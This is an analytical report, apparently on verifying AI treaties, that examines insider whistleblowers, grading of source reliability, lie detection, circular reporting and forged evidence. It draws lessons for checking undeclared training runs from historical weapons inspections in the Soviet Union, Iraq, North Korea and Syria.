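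OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with their departure. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. Both sides agree that contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason given. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence.

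The US bill might have helped them only in part. It would protect a warning to a manager about a serious danger, such as the one Korbak describes. But a company could still fire an employee for passing information to METR without permission, because METR isn't a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress.

Whichever account is true, the firings could discourage other staff from coming forward. OpenAI's engineers now know that the company may ask to see their phones, and that working with an approved evaluator may not protect them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

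Many AI company staff have voiced concern about the speed of AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Wang's rough estimate that the 1,386 people who signed the July letter on pacing AI were about 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. But signing a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed is much safer than telling an outsider how many chips a run used, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many insiders would reveal a secret.

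### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Companies can also give outsiders inside access. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and says it is committed to embedding outside assessors.

An embedded evaluator has some advantages over an employee. He has no shares in the company to lose, and the company expects him to ask questions and report problems. With access to the job scheduler, he could check the dates of a training run and the number of chips it used. But he normally sees only what the company lets him see, and he may soften his criticism to keep his access.

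Anthropic's agreement excludes some categories of information, including model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. This could make claims about scale harder to check, because an evaluator who doesn't know how many parameters a model has can't calculate the FLOP from the model and its dataset, and has to rely on chip records. OpenAI also redacted some of the findings METR could share from the pilot. An evaluator may therefore learn that a claim is false but not be free to tell the public or a foreign government.

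The auditors due under the White House accord of 29 September may have similar problems. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls might check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without counting its chips or dating its training runs.

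The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations had already argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary access extends only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). They want mandatory, independent audits. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the OpenAI firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but a company does have a lot of control over an audit's result if it chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may publish.

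Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

An auditor with compulsory access can still miss a violation. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the auditors had a legal right to see the accounts, but employees exposed more of the frauds than the auditors did. Auditors and evaluators would probably do better if staff could safely tell them where to look, but staff at OpenAI may now want written permission before they tell an evaluator anything.

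## How far a human source can be trusted

An engineer who talks about a training run may be mistaken or lying, and a verifier can rarely check every claim. Intelligence services have the same problem with their agents, and many grade each report on a scale that the British Admiralty developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted.

### The Admiralty scale

An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information:

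| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible (in older versions, confirmed by other sources) |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade depends mainly on the source's record. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces an American version in which an A source has always been reliable and an E source has a history of invalid information. Anyone who hasn't reported before has to get an F, which doesn't mean they are untrustworthy. The number grade reflects how likely the information is to be true, given everything else the officer knows. Officers should choose the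 two grades independently, because a good source can pass on a false rumor and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

Suppose a cluster engineer reports that his company started an undeclared training run on 60,000 chips at its northern site in early March. Inspectors confirmed two of his three earlier reports and couldn't check the third, so he gets a B for reliability. Grid records show that the site's power use rose sharply in early March. An officer might therefore call the information probably true and grade the report B2. If satellite images showed that the site's only large building had no roof until May, the officer would grade the same report B5.

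The scale fits this engineer fairly well because he has reported before. Most AI whistleblowers would get an F, since few people risk their jobs more than once. The numbers have a similar problem. NATO's 2003 standard gave a 5 to information that contradicts earlier reports and a 6 to information with nothing to compare it to. The first report of a well-hidden run would contradict the company's declarations and match no other evidence, so a strict officer would give it a 5 or a 6 even if it was true.

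A verifier should also grade the engineer's claims separately, because he probably knows the start date and the number of chips but may only be assuming that the company didn't declare the run. Each grade should come with its reasons. The 2 in B2 is already based partly on the power records, so an analyst who receives the B2 and then adds those records as new evidence counts them twice.

### How officers use the grades

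Officers rarely seem to choose the two grades independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Reliable sources may have given credible information most of the time. But Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who reviewed research on the scale in 2019, suggest that officers like B2 because it makes a report look useful without making the officer look overconfident.

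In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course graded reports that had official answers. Their letter differed from the official one about 15% of the time, and their number differed about 49% of the time. A flow diagram that led them through the decision didn't help.

Samet then tested how 37 Army captains interpreted the grades. The captains judged which of two reports was more likely to be true, estimated the probability that a report with each grade was true, and repeated both tasks two weeks later. Only about a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent. The number influenced their estimates much more than the letter did. Each captain's probabilities were fairly consistent, but they varied widely between captains, so two people could read the same B2 grade and form very different beliefs about the run.

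Individual captains were also sometimes inconsistent between tasks. In about a third of cases, a captain's probabilities either tied or favored the report he had not picked. Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 captains who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so these results may overstate how consistent captains are.

In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight when judging how likely they were to use a report. A sample of 175 members of the public answered similarly. Training in the scale may therefore make little difference, although more than a third of the analysts did not say they were familiar with it.

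Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. This would remove the ambiguity of words like "usually", but it would hide how much of the probability came from trust in the source. If the engineer later turned out to be a fraud, nobody would know how far to lower the probability. For a verifier, a better number would be the likelihood ratio of the engineer's statement alone, with the power records listed separately.

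Other researchers want categories that describe what is wrong with a report. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) sets out a formal procedure for sorting reports into such categories. Benjamin Icard's scheme classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This distinguishes a liar from an honest engineer with a bad memory, who could both get an E on the Admiralty scale, but the officer still has to find out which one the source is.

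### How an honest insider gets it wrong

An insider can have excellent access and lie, or be completely honest and not know the answer. Honest insiders can be wrong in ways that an interviewer could often discover by asking how they know something:

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | A researcher reports a second run that a colleague mentioned at lunch | Ask who told him, then interview that person |
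| Partial access | A technician sees 20,000 chips in one hall and assumes that they are all the chips on the site | Ask which halls he can enter, then compare his total with chip deliveries and cooling capacity |
| Outdated knowledge | An engineer who left in June says the run stopped in July, because that was the plan | Ask when he last saw the schedule, then check power records for July |
| Inference presented as observation | A technician sees that every chip is busy and reports a training run | Ask exactly what he saw, then look for the pulse of synchronized training in the power supply |

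In the last example, the busy chips might only be serving customers. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* notes that officers need to separate facts from interpretations. An interviewer could ask the technician what was on his screen, what the job was called and who had told him what it did. He might have good evidence that 20,000 chips were busy but none that they were training anything.

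*Intuitive Theories of Behavior* (Arkes and Kajdasz, 2011) begins with a 1972 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed jurors to consider a witness's confidence when judging his accuracy. Later research on eyewitnesses suggests that confidence can be informative at a first, fair identification, but much less so after someone tells the witness he was right. An interviewer should therefore write down how sure the engineer is at the start, and shouldn't tell him that a satellite image supports his story.

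### Why an insider might lie

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, writes that agents fabricate because they have lost their access, fear that their handlers will drop them, want more money, or work for the other side. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, was writing in the CIA's own journal. He adds that most walk-ins, people who approach an intelligence service uninvited, are deranged, fabricating, planted by an adversary or otherwise unhelpful. But some of the most valuable agents started as walk-ins, so a service can't turn them all away.

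A source who lies for money may never have had access, or may have lost it and kept selling information. A verifier can test for access by asking him for a detail that a sensor could later confirm, such as when the cluster will next stop for maintenance. If a real insider would get this right 90% of the time and a guesser 5% of the time, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is strong evidence of access. It is weaker evidence that his other claims are true, because a source with real access can still invent a banned run to raise his price.

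An asylum seeker has a reason to make his knowledge sound as valuable as possible. Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose false claims about mobile weapons laboratories helped make the case for war in 2003, was seeking asylum in Germany. An interviewer can record a source's complete account before asking specific questions, then check whether later additions follow those questions. It would also help if different officials decided the asylum claim, without considering how valuable his information seemed.

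A source's grievance is hard to interpret, because companies often punish people for reporting. An engineer may be angry because he lost his job for telling the truth. He may also be right about the size and dates of a training run but wrong about his manager's motives. The interviewer can ask him for facts that favor the company, and for messages he wrote before the dispute, to check whether his account has changed.

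Someone planted by an adversary could pass the maintenance test. The adversary runs the cluster, so it can tell him when maintenance will happen or stop the cluster to match his prediction. He might then send inspectors to the wrong building, or make a false accusation so that they distrust the next real whistleblower. A better test is to ask for information that would hurt the adversary if revealed, such as the location of a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Even then, a state with three hidden sites might give up the smallest to protect the others.

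### Catching lies in an interview

People are bad at recognizing lies from the way someone talks or behaves. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments in which nearly 25,000 people judged whether others were lying, without any special equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 47% of lies but also called 39% of true statements lies. An interviewer's feeling that someone is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else. Most of the lies had low stakes, so the results might differ for an engineer who could go to prison, but they give an interviewer little reason to trust instinct.

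The polygraph, which records signals such as breathing and sweating, detects lies better than chance but is a poor way to screen staff. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) shows why with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test that caught eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

AI may eventually do better at detecting lies. Mulligan cites a 2025 system that used facial movements, gaze and head position to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to be less accurate in the field. Even if it correctly classified 98% of both liars and truth-tellers, a verifier who interviewed 1,000 employees, ten of them liars, would get about ten correct alarms and 20 false ones. The verifier could reasonably use those alarms to choose whom to question again, but they would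 be far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

Asking better questions seems a more promising way to detect lies than watching faces. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees question mock suspects, some of whom had stolen a wallet. Half of the trainees had learned to hold back their evidence until the suspect had given a full account. Their judgments of whether a suspect was lying were about 85% accurate, compared with 56% for the other trainees. The guilty suspects didn't know what evidence the interviewer had, so their stories often contradicted it.

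A verifier could test human sources by asking them about events for which it already has technical evidence. Suppose its power records show that a site ran at full load through March, except for a three-day stop. The verifier could ask the site's engineers to describe the whole month before mentioning the records. If an engineer claimed that the chips had been idle since February, the verifier would have good reason to doubt that engineer's account.

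The result comes from one experiment with a staged theft. The method works only if the interviewer has relevant evidence to hold back, and it would be less effective at a declared site, where the state knows what the inspectors' meters have recorded and can coach its staff to give answers that match. Evidence the state doesn't know about, such as a leaked delivery record, would be more useful.

### One source counted several times

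Suppose the cluster engineer tells a journalist about the secret run. A newspaper publishes the story without naming him, a foreign intelligence service repeats it to an ally, and a think tank cites both. An analyst now has three reports that look independent, but all come from one engineer. Analysts call this circular reporting because a service can receive its own claim back from another organization and treat it as confirmation.

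If the analyst starts with a 5% chance of a banned run and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, three independent reports raise the chance to 77%, but three reports that all come from the engineer raise it to only 17%. Repetition could also change a report's rating on the Admiralty scale from 2 to 1, because older versions define a 1 as information that other sources have confirmed.

Shared mistakes are good evidence of a common source. Before the Iraq war, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA reports of an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The documents describing the deal turned out to be forgeries. A US presidential commission later found that errors in the forgeries also appeared in the service's February 2002 report, so the documents couldn't confirm that report. If three reports about a training run all give the same wrong name for a building, they probably have the same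 origin.

A more direct check is to ask each organization how it knows. Intelligence services usually refuse to name their agents, but they could say whether the source works at the site, when he last saw the cluster, and whether he has also talked to the press. Two services might also let one trusted official compare their sources' names without telling either service who the other's source is.

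Analysts need to keep tracing claims to their origin after a source is discredited, because his claims may survive in other reports. They may not correct for this well on their own. Two experiments suggest that new information about a source's reliability changes analysts' judgments less when they have a lot of information to deal with.

### Comparing explanations

Analysts also need to consider explanations that nobody has suggested to them. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA officer Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

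The explanations for the engineer's report might be an undeclared training run, a new service for customers, an honest mistake or a planted story. The jump in power use fits the first two equally well, so it can't help decide between them. It could also fit a planted story, if the company had timed the story to match. The table makes this easy to see, whereas an analyst who only asked whether the evidence supported the engineer would probably have said yes.

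Tests of the method have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had just learned the method and to others from the same cohort who hadn't. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. By contrast, using simple arithmetic to make each analyst's probabilities add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

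Dhami and colleagues (2019) found that analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The method isn't much use to a busy inspectorate if trained analysts don't follow all of it, though it might work better if they did.

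Listing the explanations still seems worthwhile, since it takes a few minutes and can reveal that a piece of evidence is useless. The verifier could then ask several analysts to estimate the probabilities separately, and then average their answers, but averaging won't help if the analysts all rely on the same false report.

### Forged evidence and the case for human sources

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important. One of the three reasons is that AI will make technical intelligence easy to get, so having it will give a government less of an advantage over its rivals. Information that only people can provide, such as a leader's intentions or the contents of a computer with no outside connection, will remain valuable.

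Second, he expects AI to flood electronic intelligence with fakes. A state could produce ten fake phone calls for every real one, and a human agent might be able to tell which were real. Third, AI may make electronic communication less secure, but an agent can still leave a memory card at an agreed place.

The first argument is convincing for claims about training runs. Several governments could count the cooling fans at the same data center and learn about the same amount, but a government with a source on the research team might also learn what the model was for. The third argument is weaker, because Mulligan also expects AI to make surveillance much cheaper. Cameras and small drones could follow every suspected intelligence officer, and software could search old recordings for the person who picked up the card. He thinks there are limits to this, but an engineer in a heavily monitored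 country might still be unwilling to take the risk.

The second argument depends on the agent being genuine, and Mulligan himself explains how AI could help fabricators. A fabricator could give a language model his colleagues' names, his organization's structure and his own earlier reports, then ask for a plausible new report. He could run the model on his own computer so nobody else would see the request. He could also make convincing photographs and documents, which used to require help from an intelligence agency.

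The International Atomic Energy Agency exposed the Niger forgeries with simple checks. One letter, for example, was dated October 2000 but carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. A forger could now ask a language model to look for such mistakes before handing anything over.

Identities are also easier to fake. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. A false whistleblower might face less scrutiny than that, especially if he insisted on staying anonymous.

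More fakes would make every stranger's report weaker evidence, including the genuine ones. Suppose 100 people a year approach a verifier with claims about secret training runs, and five of them are genuine. If vetting accepts 90% of the genuine ones and 5% of the fakes, about half of the people it accepts are genuine. If AI makes fakes five times as common and twice as likely to pass, that share falls to about 9%.

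Mulligan proposes using AI for vetting as well. An AI system could handle the first conversation with a walk-in, and drones could check that an agent works where he says he does. This might expose someone who had invented his job, but it wouldn't catch a real employee with forged documents. Mulligan may well be right that human sources will become more valuable. But that seems most true of people whom an officer has met in person and whose earlier reports have proved accurate, and most AI whistleblowers will be strangers offering files.

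An agreement could help protect a verifier against forged files by requiring operators to send it a cryptographic hash of their job logs every day. If an engineer later leaked a log, the verifier could compute its hash and compare it with the one the operator had sent. A match would show that the log was the operator's own and that nobody had changed it since. A mismatch could mean either that the engineer had forged the log or that the operator had hashed a false one. The verifier would then have to compare both versions with something that neither the engineer nor the operator could have rewritten, such as its own power readings from those days.

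## Weapons inspections that combined informants and sensors

Weapons inspectors and intelligence services have checked informants' claims against satellite images and laboratory samples for decades. In a few cases, official inquiries or historians later worked out the truth, so we can see what each kind of evidence contributed and where combining them led to mistakes.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

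The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a huge expansion of its own program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes a 900-page study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that is still one of the main sources on the Soviet program.

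American satellites photographed many of the Soviet biological weapons sites, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, because both need fermenters, cold storage and places to keep animals. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, some of them in Biopreparat, a supposedly pharmaceutical organization. When at least 66 people died of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe it.

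Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in October 1989, had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes (University of Maryland, 2013), so he knew firsthand what the work was for. He revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, a more senior Biopreparat official, defected in 1992 and added many details.

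The two governments used Pasechnik's account to press Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, including his old institute. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors knew which rooms to ask for and found equipment that made little sense for civilian work, such as a chamber for testing explosions. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had worked on offensive biological weapons, according to The Spectator (1993).

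The defectors' most important claims, about the program's existence, size and purpose, were right. They knew less about the rest. Even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the top-level decisions. Leitenberg and Zilinskas couldn't establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against, but they did reject some well-known stories, finding for example that the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering biological bomblets on its SS-18 missiles.

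Russia later let foreign experts into more of the civilian sites but never opened its military laboratories. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* reports that one of these, Sergiyev Posad-6, has gained ten buildings since 2022. Some have features of high-security laboratories, but the images can't show whether the scientists inside are developing vaccines or weapons, so analysts know about as little about the work there as they did before Pasechnik defected.

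### Hussein Kamel and the missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq denied having made biological weapons. UNSCOM disproved this with a method similar to the material accounting that analysts use for chips. It learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was enough to supply them for nearly two centuries. The inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with the figures in early 1995, and in July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

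On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Twelve days later, Iraqi officials took the inspectors to his farm, where, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they saw more than a hundred trunks and boxes of documents. Iraq claimed that Kamel had been hiding them, but The Independent reported that the papers looked surprisingly clean for a chicken farm. Most likely, the government expected Kamel to reveal the program and wanted to confess first and blame him. If so, his departure prompted Iraq to reveal a large part of the evidence before the inspectors had asked him anything.

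UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records a conversation of about three hours with Kamel in Amman on 22 August. Some of the questioning was poor. When Kamel said that Iraq had put biological agents into "very few" missile warheads, the head of UNSCOM asked whether there were 25, and Kamel said yes. Iraq's declared total was 25, but Kamel's answer adds little support for it because the question contained the number.

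In a more useful exchange, an IAEA official showed Kamel a faxed document about the nuclear program. The agency already thought it was a fake. Kamel didn't know this, but he also called it false and pointed out mistakes in it. His agreement was some evidence that he would answer honestly about things the inspectors could check.

Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and that "nothing remained". The inspectors told him they couldn't find traces of the destruction. Nine years later, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that he was right. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential inquiry, adds that Saddam had ordered Kamel to destroy the weapons in 1991, so he was unusually well placed to know.

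He wasn't reliable about everything. He disputed the inspectors' account of a crash program to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the IAEA later concluded that the program had existed.

Documents and purchase records supported much of what Kamel revealed about past weapons, but almost nothing could confirm that those weapons were gone, because Iraq had destroyed them in secret and kept poor records. Los Angeles Times (2003) reports that the Bush administration later used the missing items to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. By then Kamel could no longer be questioned, because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and Saddam's supporters had killed him within days.

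An engineer who says his company deleted a banned model would leave a verifier with the same problem. If he instead says the model still exists, he might be able to produce a copy.

### Curveball and the wall

By 2000, the United States had no inspectors in Iraq and little new intelligence about it. Curveball, the asylum seeker mentioned earlier, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his story to the US Defense Department, which sent out almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. The department's collectors did not try to vet him because they thought that was the analysts' job.

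Curveball said that trucks drove in and out of a building at Djerf al Nadaf, where he had worked. CBS News reports that when American and German experts compared notes in Munich in February 2001, the satellite images looked very close to his description, except that a wall stood across the trucks' route. The wall appeared in images going back to 1998.

The WMD Commission found that analysts discounted the wall because the rest of the story seemed plausible. The analysts also guessed that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying satellite images.

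The wall should have counted for much more than Curveball's accurate description of the buildings, not less. He had worked there, so he could describe the buildings correctly whether or not he was lying about the weapons, and the match had a likelihood ratio of about 1. As a CIA officer argued in December 2002, it proved only that he had been to the place. Suppose there was a 5% chance of seeing such a wall if trucks used the route, allowing for Iraqi deception, and a 50% chance if they didn't. An analyst who had been 60% confident in the story should then have dropped to about 13%.

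The sources that seemed to confirm Curveball's account were weak too:

- A second asylum seeker supplied one report and later withdrew it.
- A source connected to an Iraqi exile group also supplied one report. The Defense Department declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled the report, so analysts started using it again in July.
- A fourth source supplied a single report about laboratories on trucks and railway cars.

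The October 2002 intelligence estimate attributed its claims about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, and few readers could have guessed that nearly everything came from one man, code-named Curveball. Even the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service assumed there was other evidence. A German official had told him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, but he didn't think the warning was very important.

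After the invasion, Curveball also affected how physical evidence was interpreted. American troops found two trailers, and from photographs Curveball picked out parts that he said resembled those in the laboratories. The CIA called the trailers probable weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Ordinary records finally disproved Curveball's story. He claimed to have seen an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

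Most of these checks were possible before the war, at least with more help from Germany. German intelligence refused to let the CIA question Curveball properly, partly on the grounds that he spoke no English and wouldn't talk to Americans. But when an American met him in 2000 to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, he spoke excellent English. That discrepancy alone should have made the CIA push harder for access.

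Most US agencies thought that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors, who had access to the country, correctly identified the tubes as rocket parts. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake*, a former inspector describes how the IAEA examined Iraq's purchase records, factories and stocks of rockets. Inspectors could settle what the tubes were for because the tubes, the rockets and the paperwork were all still there.

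### What states tell the inspectors

The IAEA has no spies of its own. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, combines them with its own limited information, and investigates sites that look suspicious.

North Korea was the first big test of this arrangement. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its laboratories and analyzed the dust. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium, which chemists remove when they separate the plutonium. The amount of americium that has built up since then therefore gives the date:

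share of plutonium-241 that has decayed = 1 − 2^(−years / 14.3)

A share of 4.7% means the separation took place about one year ago, and 13.5% means three years ago. The dust indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, so the declaration was false.

Producing the missing plutonium would have left waste, and American satellites had photographed two likely storage sites. Older images showed what North Korea had built there, and newer ones showed that it had since covered some of the construction with earth and planted trees. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA asked to visit both sites. North Korea refused, claiming they were ordinary military sites.

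On 22 February, the agency's board of governors looked at the American images in a closed meeting. This was new, and some members were uneasy about an international agency relying on one country's intelligence. But the agency could also show them its own laboratory results, and errors in the two sources were independent. The board gave North Korea a month to open the sites. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspection never took place.

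The combined evidence convinced a board of 35 countries, including some that distrusted the United States, but it couldn't get inspectors inside. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, say that the failures in Iraq and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection rights in countries that accept it. In those countries, inspectors can now usually get into more places at 24 hours' notice.

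A government shares only the tips that suit its interests, and inspectors can't see what it withholds. Inspectors also need to avoid becoming spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq. The reports gave Iraq a good argument against letting the inspectors return. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion, with more reason, because stolen model parameters are immediately useful. Governments should probably give information to the inspectors and receive only their conclusions in return.

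Governments also hold back information to protect their sources. A satellite image is easier to share than an agent's report, since the other side already knows satellites fly overhead. An agency that has only a human source could give inspectors a location and date to ask about without explaining how it knows. The inspectors would then have to find their own evidence, which also helps prevent them from counting the source twice.

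### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program. Four years later, The New York Times reported that American satellites had spotted a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, and that intelligence officials suspected an underground reactor or plutonium plant. The images did not show what the site was for, and the public evidence included no account from anyone who had worked inside.

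North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in without a formal payment, around the time the United States was offering more food aid. A team spent several days there in May and found an unfinished, mostly empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and wasn't well suited to housing either. A second visit in May 2000 found no significant change.

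The suspicion was reasonable but apparently wrong, and the visits did much more to resolve it than additional images would have. The nine months between the news report and the first visit didn't matter much, since North Korea would have struggled to remove a half-built reactor without it showing in satellite images. The team could also use the shape of the tunnels to judge what might fit in them later.

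Inspectors who reached a data center nine months after a tip would learn much less. Our 100,000-chip site could finish nine 29-day runs in that time. The chips would still be there but would look the same whatever they had computed.

### Photographs from inside al-Kibar

American analysts had seen a large, isolated building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria but couldn't work out its purpose from overhead images, because Syria had enclosed it in plain walls and hidden the usual signs of a reactor. In 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs from the ground, including some taken inside the building during construction. According to David Makovsky's 2012 account in The New Yorker, Israeli agents had copied them from the computer of a Syrian official, who never knew he was a source.

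The photographs showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. American analysts checked whether the building in the photographs was the one in their satellite images by comparing its shape and the positions of its openings before the outer walls went up. Both matched. This is good evidence, although a skilled forger with the same satellite images might have reproduced some of these details. After Israeli aircraft bombed the building on 6 September 2007, the wreckage exposed parts of the interior that no satellite had been able to see. These also matched the photographs, and a forger couldn't have copied them from older satellite images.

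US officials presented the case in April 2008. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but, based on the physical evidence alone, low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant for separating the plutonium. They still thought weapons were the most likely purpose, since the reactor seemed unsuited to anything else. They were sensible to report the two conclusions separately, and an agency with leaked photographs of an undeclared data center should do the same. The photographs might prove that 100,000 chips exist but provide very little evidence of what they are for.

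The IAEA only heard the details more than seven months after the bombing, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly complained about the delay. By then Syria had removed the wreckage and put up another building. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 still found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

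The photographs were decisive because they showed things that satellites couldn't. But because of the delay, the only neutral investigators had to work from traces in the soil, and Syria could keep denying everything for years.

### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-known rules for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. It can, however, hide things unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. The inspectorate's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members object.

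The target country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can then dispute the site's boundaries, but must let the inspectors inside the final boundary within 108 hours of their arrival. Until then, the inspectors can watch the exits and search vehicles.

These rules would work fairly well for finding a cluster of chips, since nobody could secretly remove 100,000 of them in five days with inspectors at the gate, but they would be bad at preserving evidence of what the chips had been doing. The parameters of a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 take up about 810 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an operator could send them elsewhere in 11 minutes, then wipe the originals. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would therefore need to have records before the challenge, such as regular hashes of the job logs or readings from their own meters.

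No member appears to have ever demanded a challenge inspection under the convention. This may be because the threat of inspection deters violations, but it seems at least as likely that governments are afraid to demand one. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, could face a counter-accusation, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. If an inspectorate could order visits itself and made many routine ones, each visit would be less of an accusation.

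### What to do when the evidence is ambiguous

Most suspicions will never become as clear as al-Kibar. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses, which would look something like this at a data center:

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator explains a gap in its logs or a jump in power use | A guilty operator gains time |
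| Focused investigation | Inspectors interview more staff and check more chips at the suspect site | The choice of site may expose an informant |
| More intrusive verification | Tests reveal more than a pass or fail, and inspectors may eventually read the code | The operator loses secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The operator turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation | Innocent operators lose money |
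| Partial penalty or threat | Other parties impose a limited sanction without proof | They will punish some innocent parties |

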